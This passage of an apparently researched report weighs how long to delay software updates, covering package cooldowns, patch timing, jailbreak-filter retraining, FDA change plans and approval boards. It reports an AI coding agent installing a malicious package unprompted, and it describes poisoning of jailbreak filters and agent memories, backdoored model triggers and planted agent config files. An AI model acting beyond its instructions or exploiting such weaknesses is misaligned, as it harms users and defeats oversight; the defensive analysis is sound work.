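The main package managers, the programs that install packages, added minimum-age settings within about half a year. Willison (2026) dates the additions to September 2025 for pnpm and Yarn, October for Bun, December for uv, January 2026 for pip and February for npm. In most of them, the setting was off by default. Version 11 of pnpm later made a one-day wait the default.

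The threat was growing at the same time. StepSecurity counted six attacks on trusted components between August 2025 and January 2026, and 50 in the following six and a half months. StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, but it did not count new packages that were malicious from the start, which are far more common.

GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) announced an optional waiting period. On 14 July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for routine updates, but not for security fixes (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Projects can change the period or turn it off. GitHub reasoned that three days is longer than most of these attacks last and doesn't delay updates more than necessary. Other tools had also settled on three days, so programmers would find the same behaviour when they moved between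 them.

The default would have stopped only part of the axios attack. GitGuardian could still examine 527 of the 895 upgrades, and Dependabot had opened pull requests for 111 of those 527, about a fifth. Many of the others may have come from programmers or AI agents who installed the newest version themselves, and a Dependabot setting does not affect those installs. GitGuardian also investigated a case in which an AI coding agent updated an experimental project unprompted and installed the malicious LiteLLM release. GitGuardian advises setting a minimum release age in every package manager on a machine, even unused ones, because an agent may pick any of them.

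Semgrep, a company that makes security software, required its own programmers to wait a week before using new package releases. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) explains that the company exempted packages written internally so that colleagues wouldn't have to wait a week for each other's changes. Programmers can also add their own exemptions when they need a new feature or repair. This makes the rule easy to work with, but the wait then protects more against carelessness than against an employee, or an intruder with an employee's account, who wants to get around it.

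### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait depend on others getting hacked first. Those who never set a waiting period become unpaid testers. If they waited too, malware might stay hidden until everybody's waiting period ran out.

Woodruff replied that the scheme relies on security companies that scan new releases, not on victims (InfoQ, *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates*, 2026). A scanner can download a package and examine its code without installing it on a machine that holds anything valuable.

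In a simple model, the benefit of a waiting period depends on who finds the malware. Suppose scanners examine every release and find half of the remaining malicious ones every 12 hours. A quarter remain undetected after one day, one in 64 after three days and about one in 16,000 after a week, so everyone benefits even if everyone waits. But suppose only victims find malware, and one installation in 1,000 leads to a report. It then takes about 1,000 installations to expose an attack, whenever they happen. If everyone waits three days, roughly the same number of people get hacked three days later.

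It is hard to say what share of real attacks scanners would have caught alone, because the evidence on how people found them is mixed. A victim's crash exposed the attack on LiteLLM. Maintainers withdrew malicious versions of xinference, another Python package for AI, within hours of the first report from a user. StepSecurity credits its own automated analysis with flagging the malicious axios release, but it also recorded the malware contacting the attackers from a project that had installed the release. Many accounts, such as GitHub's of the chalk and debug attacks, credit "the community" without explaining whether the finders had installed the package.

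Scanners may have flagged the LiteLLM release soon after its upload. The public database OSV (2026) has a record of version 1.82.8 from an automated analysis project, timestamped 11:15, which is 23 minutes after the upload and before FutureSearch's discovery. But the timestamp does not prove that anyone had seen a warning by then, and the record's import timestamp is two days later.

Some signs of an attack are easy to check without running the code. Willison (2026) noted that the malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM had no matching release on GitHub, where their maintainers normally announce new versions. The same was true of Microsoft's durabletask. An automated check for this could have flagged all three within minutes, though an attacker who had also taken over the GitHub account could create a matching release.

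Woodruff's reply is therefore plausible, but the success of waiting so far doesn't prove it, because many people were still installing releases immediately. Attackers will also adapt if more people wait. They may test their malware against the common scanners before publishing it, but they can't test it on every unusual machine where it might crash.

The free-rider essay proposes moving the delay into the registry. Each new version would spend a few days in an *upload queue*, open to scanners and volunteer testers but not to ordinary users. Debian Linux already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue would protect people who had never heard of cooldowns and anyone who typed a one-off installation command. The registry could also notify a package's maintainers of a waiting release. In most of these attacks the maintainers had not authorised any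 release, so the notice alone might expose the attack. This seems better than leaving each project to set its own delay, although the registry would need staff to let urgent releases through.

### Attackers who can wait longer

No waiting period of ordinary length would have stopped the attack on xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Using the name Jia Tan, the attacker began contributing useful work in late 2021 and became a maintainer about a year later, without stealing a credential. In late February 2024 they published a version with a hidden backdoor that would let them run commands on many servers through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

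Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. Waiting two weeks or even a month would not have kept the backdoor out. Debian's queue didn't either, as the malicious version had already passed from Debian's unstable edition into testing. Freund found the backdoor because he was running new software that most people had not yet received, which supports the free-rider objection.

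A thief with a stolen credential could try to outlast a waiting period by having the malware do nothing for its first ten days. Datadog expects patient attackers to try this as waiting becomes common, and notes that code takes longer to discover if it does not run on installation. But during those ten days the maintainer may notice a release they never made, and anyone who compares it with the previous version may find the added code. The attacker in the xz case avoided the risk of being noticed by the maintainer by being one. A waiting period should still stop many thieves, but it offers little protection against someone willing to spend two years on one package.

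Attackers can also avoid the wait by changing an old version. Programmers often refer to a build tool by a label such as "v5", and anyone who controls the project can point that label at different code. In the Trivy attack, attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels on one of its tools. This created no new release, so a waiting period did not apply. The remedy is to refer to the code by its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the code does. This can still fail if a bot is allowed to update the hash, and GitGuardian found a few projects where a bot had done this.

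### Age and integrity

Waiting 30 days to install a new package helps only because other people are likely to examine it in the meantime, so its age alone does not make it safe. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that age reduces one kind of risk but "does not establish integrity". The argument is correct, though Sonatype has an interest in making it because it sells a product that inspects releases and blocks suspicious ones.

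A three-day wait therefore gives more protection for a popular package than for an obscure one. Axios has millions of users and several companies watching it. When a package has only 200 users, three days may pass without anyone looking at a new release, apart from any automated scanners that cover the whole registry. The incidents in the table all involved packages important enough to attract attention, so waiting may protect users of other packages less than those incidents suggest.

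### How far this carries over to model updates

The evidence applies best to text files that AI agents load from public collections, such as instructions for a task, because outsiders can read these files and compare versions, as they can with packages. Attackers already use such files. In June 2026 somebody used stolen credentials to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's public projects. When a person opened the project in an AI coding tool, the files ran a program that stole passwords. But scanners may be worse at catching attacks in plain instructions than in code. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tried on agents' memories missed more than half of the attacks written as ordinary facts or past experience.

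A model with public weights also has many potential inspectors, but they have poorer tools. Someone who compares two versions of a software package can spot a new line that sends passwords to a strange address. The same comparison between two model checkpoints shows billions of slightly different numbers, so inspectors have to test the model's behaviour. They are unlikely to find a backdoor like those Souly and colleagues planted unless they happen to use the trigger. Three days of public testing would probably catch a model that insulted every user, but not one that wrote insecure code for a single programming library.

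Private corrections may have no independent inspectors. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine the votes it trains on, and Cursor's users can't see the sessions used to train a new checkpoint.

Detection times for software packages are also a poor guide to how long a model update should wait. Users exposed ChatGPT's flattery within about two days only because they already had the update. Holding it back and repeating the same tests would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI took months to trace its models' tendency to mention goblins, even with the public using them. An operator who delays a private correction therefore has to provide its own inspectors, where a popular package would get them from outside, and base the wait on how long their tests take.

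## When waiting to apply a fix costs more than it saves

A three-day wait does little harm when a new release only adds a feature. But when the release closes a security hole, the hole stays open during the wait, and the release itself may show attackers where to look. The operator has to weigh two risks, because the release looks safer with each day that nobody finds a fault in it, while an attack on the unrepaired system becomes more likely.

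### The patch-timing model of 2002

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this comparison into a rule for system administrators. A *patch* is an update that fixes a flaw. They were thinking of clumsy patches, not malicious ones, but much the same reasoning applies to both. The rule uses five quantities:

- e_patch is the cost of applying the patch.
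- e_recover is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch.
- e_breach is the cost of recovering from a break-in.
- p_fail(t) is the chance, t days after release, that the patch is faulty although nobody has noticed yet.
- p_breach(t) is the chance that leaving the system unpatched leads to a break-in.

The administrator should patch at the earliest time t when

p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach.

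The left side is the expected cost of patching, which falls as other people try the patch. The right side is the expected cost of not patching, which rises as attackers learn about the flaw and share tools for exploiting it.

Suppose that applying a patch takes $100 of staff time, fixing a faulty patch costs $5,000, and a break-in costs $50,000. If 18% of new patches are faulty, patching on the day of release costs $1,000 on average, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a break-in is at least 2%. Once other users have exposed half of the faulty patches, about 10% of the remaining ones are faulty, and patching is worth doing if the chance of a break-in is at least 1.2%.

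The 18% comes from the researchers' survey of 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of software flaws. Of these, 24 had no patch, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches for the other 112. Half of the 20 faults came to light within 17.5 days, and the slowest took 500. New discoveries slowed after about ten days and again after about thirty, so Beattie and colleagues advised administrators to patch at one of those two points.

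This advice used only half of the model. The researchers could not measure the chance of a break-in, because many victims never reported one and nobody knew how many vulnerable machines there were. Ten days was also early, since at most half of the faults in their data had appeared by then. They acknowledged that, with only 20 faulty patches in the sample, the two slowdowns might be due to chance. They added in a footnote that the delay would become much less effective if everyone adopted it. Programmers now make the same free-rider objection to cooldowns.

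### How soon attackers strike

Attackers have since become much faster at exploiting flaws. Google's researchers measured an average of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026) reported an estimate of −7 days for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security business Mandiant. The negative figure means that, on average, attackers were using a flaw a week before its patch came out.

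Many users can still have time to patch when the average is negative. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before its patch. The average is −7 days, but anyone who patched within two days would have avoided nine of the ten attacks. An outlier like this distorts the median less, and the median has fallen too. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a median of zero for 2025 from a dataset called the Zero Day Clock, so at least half of the exploited flaws were attacked by the day they became public. In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

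The dates behind such figures are often unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected public evidence on 3,758 exploited flaws. For most, the earliest "exploitation" date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which could be years after the first attack. Only 590 had a dated patch. After removing unreliable and same-day dates, they found 307 flaws that were patched before the first evidence of exploitation and 59 that were patched after it, by a median of 7.6 days. In an earlier version of their data, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published attack code.

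Amazon's evidence comes from direct observation rather than catalogues. CJ Moses, its chief information security officer, reported that attackers tried to exploit a flaw in React within hours of its disclosure on 3 December 2025. Cloudflare was rushing to block the same flaw when it caused its own December outage. In October 2026, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit two flaws in PHP, a common web programming language, four days before they became public.

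AI tools can shorten the time further, because a fix shows where the flaw was. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose patches were available on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, developers had added the fix to the code before anyone published a description of the flaw, with a median gap of 18 days. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the changed lines can exploit it during that gap. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, described a system built to do this. Attackers may not even need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a programmer whose AI agents had found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch existed.

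*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign investigated by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August 2026, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program, using two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents broke into the first victim in under four hours, and the campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. If the fixes came out on the day of disclosure, a three-day wait would have ended the day before the attack, and a seven-day wait three days after it began.

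AI's share of the overall speed-up is less clear. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and *Certifying Ghosts* warns that its data do not prove AI was responsible. By September 2026, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

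These times cover only the flaws that somebody attacked, and attackers ignore most flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large US organisations that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find flaws. Before the organisations had access, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in their products within a month of disclosure. The organisations then more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, while the number exploited did not change. Anthropic chose the organisations, so they may differ from the comparison group in other ways. If the result holds more widely, AI is giving operators many more fixes to install, most of them less urgent, but a few with almost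 no time to install them before an attack.

Many organisations already delay fixes far longer than any waiting period would. Known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch, according to a Moody's report (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). For an organisation that slow, dropping a three-day cooldown would make little difference.

### Calculating the best wait

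An illustration with invented numbers shows when waiting pays. Suppose each day without the new release costs an operator h dollars in expected harm. The release is malicious with probability p, and installing a malicious release does H dollars of harm. Other people catch malicious releases at a rate of m a day, so that a share e^(−md) is still undetected after d days. A wait of d days then costs on average

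hd + pHe^(−md).

Waiting slightly longer adds cost at a rate of h a day and removes risk at a rate of mpHe^(−md). The total is lowest when these two rates are equal, which gives

d = ln(pHm/h)/m,

or no wait at all if the result is negative.

Suppose one release in a thousand is malicious (p = 0.001), installing a malicious release does $1 million of harm (H), and m = 1, so other people catch half of the malicious releases within about 17 hours. The best wait is then 4.6 days if each day of waiting costs $10, 2.3 days if it costs $100, and none if it costs $1,000 or more. Beattie and colleagues' rule is to apply the fix when the rising cost of waiting equals the falling expected loss from a malicious release. At $100 a day, this happens after 1.7 days, which is slightly too early and brings the total expected cost to $349 instead of $330.

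| Cost of each day's wait | Half caught in 1.7 hours (m = 10) | Half caught in 17 hours (m = 1) | Half caught in 7 days (m = 0.1) | Half caught in 69 days (m = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 17 hours | 4.6 days | 23 days | No wait |
| $100 | 11 hours | 2.3 days | No wait | No wait |
| $1,000 | 5.5 hours | No wait | No wait | No wait |

*Best waiting time for p = 0.001 and H = $1 million.*

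Slower detection can make the best wait either longer or shorter. If each day of waiting costs $10, the best wait rises from 4.6 days to 23 when detection becomes ten times slower, because the operator needs longer to get the same assurance. If detection becomes ten times slower again, each day of waiting removes so little risk that waiting is no longer worthwhile. When detection is very fast, waiting a few hours is worthwhile even at $1,000 a day. Most of the malicious packages described in the previous section were caught within hours, so a short wait is probably worthwhile for some urgent fixes too.

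Now suppose that nobody ever catches half of the malicious releases. With m = 1 and a daily cost of $100, the best wait falls from 2.3 days to 1.6, and the total cost rises from $330 to $761. Of this, $500 is the expected harm from attacks that no wait would expose. The operator would gain more from better inspection, or from limiting what an installed package can reach, than from adjusting the wait.

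The daily cost h depends on what the release fixes. Suppose that once attackers start exploiting a flaw, an operator without the fix has a 1% chance of a $1 million break-in over the next month. If there is a 1.4% chance that attackers will exploit a newly disclosed flaw, the expected harm is $140 a month, or about $5 a day. With m = 1, the best wait is 5.4 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the expected harm is $10,000 a month, or $333 a day, and the best wait is 1.1 days. If a break-in would probably happen within the first week, the same $10,000 is spread over seven days, or about $1,430 a day, and the operator should install the fix at once.

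Operators will seldom know p well either. If only one release in ten thousand is malicious, the best wait falls from 4.6 days to 2.3 when each day of delay costs $10, and there should be no wait when it costs $100. A rule that exempts every "security fix" from the wait speeds through many releases that could safely have waited a few days. An operator could reserve the exemption for fixes to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, or could easily exploit on the operator's own system.

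### The emergency path and how attackers could abuse it

Dependabot's three-day wait doesn't apply to security fixes, so an attacker with a stolen password has a reason to disguise malware as an urgent fix. Woodruff replied in December 2025 that this is harder than it looks. Dependabot identifies a security fix by an advisory in GitHub's database that describes the flaw and lists the version that repairs it, not by the release's own notes. An attacker would therefore have to get a false advisory into the database as well as publish the package, and the advisory would draw attention to the release.

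The reply is convincing for attackers who expect to lose a stolen credential within hours, because they have little time to invent a flaw and persuade a reviewer that it exists.

It is weaker against an attacker who reports a real flaw. Someone who controls a package could use an AI model to find a flaw in it, report it truthfully, and put malware in the same release as the fix. The attacker in the xz case, who was already a trusted maintainer, could have done this. A reviewer who confirmed the flaw might not read the rest of the release. Even the fix might be hard to check, because *PoCEvolve* found that 70.2% of patches contained no test files.

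An attacker can also wait for someone else to report a flaw. Dependabot normally proposes the lowest version that fixes the flaw, so it would not propose a malicious version published after the real fix. But an attacker who published a fake fix before the maintainers published the real one might get the fake version named in the advisory. A programmer who reads an alarming post can also override the waiting period by hand, without checking any database, and will probably install the newest version.

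The emergency path should therefore drop the waiting period but keep the checks. Within hours, an operator can scan the release, compare it with the previous version and try it on a few machines. Maintainers can help by releasing urgent fixes separately from other changes. An operator then has good reason to pause and inspect a supposed one-line fix that arrives with 3,000 other changed lines.

Some operators can avoid the choice by switching off the vulnerable part. Beattie and colleagues left this option out of their model because they thought anyone who could do without a vulnerable service probably should not be running it. The option is more useful for AI systems. If the flaw is in the component that lets an assistant read email, for example, the operator can disable that feature for two days while others examine the fix. Each day of waiting then inconveniences users instead of risking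 a break-in.

### Safety filters that learn from a few attacks

AI companies face a similar choice with their chatbots' filters. Many companies run a separate, smaller model that screens for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful help it would normally refuse. They have to correct the filter when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a filter could adapt after seeing very few attacks. They used six jailbreaking strategies against three chatbots, including GPT-4o. For each strategy, they gave a language model one or more successful jailbreaks, had it write up to 1,000 similar ones for other harmful requests, and retrained the filter on the results. With one example of each strategy, the best method cut the success rate of further attacks by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the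 strategies, such as the same trick in a different code, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% without the generated jailbreaks and about 1.3% with them.

The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. However, Peng and colleagues had adjusted its threshold to keep refusals at their original level, and had trained it on ordinary questions from the same collection they used for the test, so it may refuse more harmless questions in real use. The chatbots and filter are more than two years old, so the exact factors are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment measured how many examples the filter needed, but not how many hours the correction took.

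*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports actual correction times for a filter that the Chinese company Sangfor sells. Since April 2026, AI agents have written and checked the training examples, retrained the filter and tested it. A correction takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time; staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff begin to confirm the threat and prepare at least 30 examples, so the total exposure time is longer. The paper does not report how long each threat had gone unnoticed.

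A new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat before release, and its score on any earlier threat may fall by no more than five points. The score counts both missed attacks and wrongful blocks. Staff retrain the filter from the same original model each round, so they can discard a bad version and later versions won't inherit its weights. But they reuse the examples kept from all earlier rounds, so they would also have to remove any poisoned examples.

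Planted examples can make a filter block harmless questions. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked the method of Peng and colleagues, which Anthropic has adopted in some of its safeguards. The simulated attacker could not change the harmless training examples or the labels. It could only submit jailbreaks that remained harmful enough for the defender to collect. Eighteen submissions were enough to poison up to 1% of the 6,000 training examples, because the method uses a model to write variants of each one. In one test, the retrained filter blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions, compared with 5% for other subjects. In other tests, the attack made the filter pass up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a certain theme.

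Such a narrow attack would barely change the overall refusal rate. Testing the system before release with a fixed set of harmless questions on each subject would reveal the attack, provided the set covered the subject the attacker chose.

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In one test, a model that screened the submissions missed 10% of the poisoned ones, or about two in 18, and wrongly rejected 4% of the clean ones. In the other, they replaced the model that writes the variants with one trained to resist manipulation, and wrongful blocking of law questions fell from 98% to zero. However, the attack used fixed wording, and they expected an adaptive attacker to do better. Neither defence limits how many training examples can come from one submission. Capping that number would reduce the multiplication, but the filter would also learn less from a single attack.

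Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat, and Ming and colleagues keep this step partly because it makes the system hard to poison. It might not stop the attack that Huang and colleagues describe, since the jailbreak really works and a reviewer could confirm it. Sangfor's later check that every example labelled harmful is actually harmful looks more promising, because the attack on law questions depends on giving harmless questions that label. Nobody appears to have tested this check against that attack.

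Removing people from the process has its own risks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that adapts when a prompt looks unfamiliar. In Ming and colleagues' tests, false claims about territory, which look like ordinary text, never triggered this adaptation, and the filter scored 19 on them while Sangfor's filter scored 99. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for public collections of jailbreaks, for instance every week, and uses signs of popularity to choose among them. An attacker might easily plant examples by publishing a collection and inflating its popularity.

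Peng and colleagues' results suggest that an operator could act quickly without immediately trusting a retrained filter. They also tested rules that block certain patterns of text. After one example of each attack strategy, these rules cut the success rate of the same attacks more than 15-fold, though they were less effective against altered versions. A person can read such a rule, try it on harmless questions and put it into use within hours, with an expiry date. The retrained filter, which nobody can check by reading, can go through a day or more of tests while the temporary rule blocks the most common form of the attack.

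Quick correction works best when each failure does little harm. Peng and colleagues warned that it may be inadequate where a single answer could cause great damage, because the filter learns only from attacks that have already succeeded. On such dangerous subjects, an operator might do better to block every related question as soon as one jailbreak works, and accept wrongful refusals until the new filter passes its tests.

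## Changes approved in advance: medical AI and review boards

A single wrong answer from medical software can do serious harm, so regulators review the software before sale. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI-enabled medical devices, and manufacturers generally need a new authorisation for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrained its model every few months might have to apply again each time.

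A *predetermined change control plan* avoids this. The manufacturer's application describes future changes to the device and the tests they must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Later changes that follow the plan need no new application. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in 2022, and the FDA's guidance on them is nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. However, selling a device changed in breach of its authorised plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to have such devices seized.

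FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 edition recommended the same three parts.

### A plan for reading chest X-rays

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds 85% of misplaced tubes. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on images from 12 new hospitals and to support more makes of X-ray machine.

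The description lists these two changes, how often the manufacturer expects to release updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommended including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change. For instance, finding more misplaced tubes may mean more false alarms, which push other urgent images down the queue. The manufacturer must also consider the changes together. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flattering combined changes that had looked harmless separately.

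The protocol sets the acceptance thresholds before anyone retrains the model. It also denies the developers access to the test images. These should generally come from different hospitals than the training images, so the manufacturer might train the model on images from eight of the new hospitals and test it on images from the other four.

| Measurement | Threshold set in advance | Result | Decision |
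|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes found | 95% confidence interval entirely above 85% | 364 of 400 (91%), interval 88% to 93% | Pass |
| Correctly placed tubes flagged by mistake | At most 12% | 10% | Pass |
| Misplaced tubes found on new machines | At most 3 points below the rate on old machines | 8 points below | Fail |

*Invented results for the X-ray example.*

The manufacturer could release the retrained model for the old machines but not for the new ones. Under the 2024 edition, the protocol must state that the manufacturer will record such a failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment.

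The size of the test set affects how quickly the manufacturer can release an update. If the set had only 50 misplaced tubes and the model found 46 of them (92%), the interval would run from about 81% to 97%, and the model would fail. If the four hospitals together see 100 misplaced tubes a month, the manufacturer needs four months to collect 400, even though the plan removes the wait for the FDA.

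Repeated testing can also let a bad model pass. A model that still finds only 85% of misplaced tubes has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tries 20 such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias.

It also expects them to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against the kind of gradual decline that could go unnoticed across Cursor's frequent releases.

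A change outside the plan needs a new application, even if the results are good. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer also trains the software to recognise a collapsed lung. The software does this as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes, but the plan did not mention it. In another example, the manufacturer of ventilator software makes a planned change but needs a new application because it has to use a different standard for the correct answers.

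### Automatic updates and poisoned data

A plan may cover updates that a person reviews and releases, updates that software makes by itself, or both. The FDA will consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change, and advises them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. The X-ray software might, for example, be allowed to adjust its alarm threshold within a narrow range but not to retrain the whole model unsupervised. According to Healthcare Dive, the AI devices on the market when the FDA published the 2024 edition were "locked", so automatic updates were not yet in use. Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* describes the 2025 edition.

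The FDA's 2024 edition includes data poisoning in a list of questions for manufacturers to consider. The FDA asks what would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to change how the model performs, and whether the manufacturer has a plan for rolling back an update. Not every question applies to every device, and the edition sets no minimum waiting period and no cap on how much training data one hospital may supply.

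Testing on images from different hospitals gives some protection anyway. Suppose somebody at one of the eight training hospitals relabels images so that the model ignores one brand of tube. They can't alter the test images from the other four hospitals, so the test would reveal a large drop in accuracy. But if those images include very few tubes of that brand, the poisoned model could pass.

### How many devices have such plans

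*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 (about 17%) had a plan, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA's full list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,250 by July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). The 17% figure covers only 2024 and doesn't show how many manufacturers went on to use their plans.

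At least one device, Fibresolve, has received a new model under its pre-approved plan. The software helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the update had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original device. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer also checked that the new version was not worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

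Plans for changes approved in advance will be harder to apply to devices built on another company's language model, because the supplier may change that model without following the manufacturer's plan. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026).

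### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act has a similar arrangement for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI used in recruitment, education and many medical devices. Providers must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, and Article 43(4) requires them to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". But if a system keeps learning after sale, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation, as point 2(f) of Annex IV requires. Article 3(23) also excludes planned changes from its general definition of a substantial modification.

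The main difference from the American scheme is who approves the plan. For most high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, Article 43(2) lets providers do the assessment themselves. The maker of a recruitment tool can therefore set the limits for its own future updates without prior outside approval.

The Act is more explicit than the FDA about feedback loops. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. In the X-ray example, a busy radiologist might accept the software's false alarm and record the tube as misplaced. If the manufacturer then trains on that record, the software learns to repeat the mistake. A second radiologist would help break the loop by labeling a sample of images without seeing the software's results.

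Article 15(5) requires providers, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks on training data or pre-trained components. The Act gives no figures for how much influence one contributor may have or how quickly a provider must detect an attack. But if a provider has reason to think its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. The provider can therefore switch the system off when a proper correction would take too long.

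These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Articles 15 and 20 fall under the new dates. Article 43 is in a part of the Act that isn't named in the postponement, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply. Most ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems, so these articles would probably not have covered the flattering ChatGPT update even if they had been in force.

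### Whether approval boards prevent failures

Many companies send each proposed change to a *change advisory board*, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote it. The best-known evidence on such boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google that surveys people who work in software.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises findings from a 2019 survey of almost 1,000 people. Approval by a board or senior manager was associated with slower delivery, and DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower *change fail rate*, the share of releases that cause a fault needing repair. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers on DORA's combined measures of speed and stability.

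The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, had reported much the same from earlier surveys. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they wrote that outside approval was also associated with slower recovery from failures, and concluded that such approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA's explanation is that slow approval makes teams release their work in larger batches, which are riskier and harder to repair. If a board meets every two weeks, a correction that is ready at a random time waits a week on average. If it goes out with ten other changes and something breaks, staff have 11 possible causes to examine.

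The surveys are good evidence that boards delay changes, but weaker evidence that boards don't prevent failures. Respondents reported their own teams' performance, and companies may set up boards because they have many failures. Suppose 5% of changes fail at a company with no board. At another company, with older, more fragile software, 10% would fail without a board, but its board prevents half of those failures. Both companies report a 5% failure rate, so a survey would show no benefit from the board, even though it halved the second company's failures.

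A misaligned button and a day-long outage also count equally in the change fail rate, so a board that stopped one disaster a year but let through all the small faults would hardly change it.

*The New Change Management*, from the analyst firm Forrester, reports a survey in which effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or the failure rate. Boards may do more good when they concentrate on the riskiest changes than when they review everything.

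Boards also seldom reject changes. A review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which covered about a million changes at financial firms, found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none in 2019, according to sysdesign-wiki. A board that approves everything has no record of catching a bad change, but it may still reduce risk, since engineers may prepare more carefully when they expect questions, or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. The wiki's conclusion that such a board can't be filtering out risk therefore goes too far.

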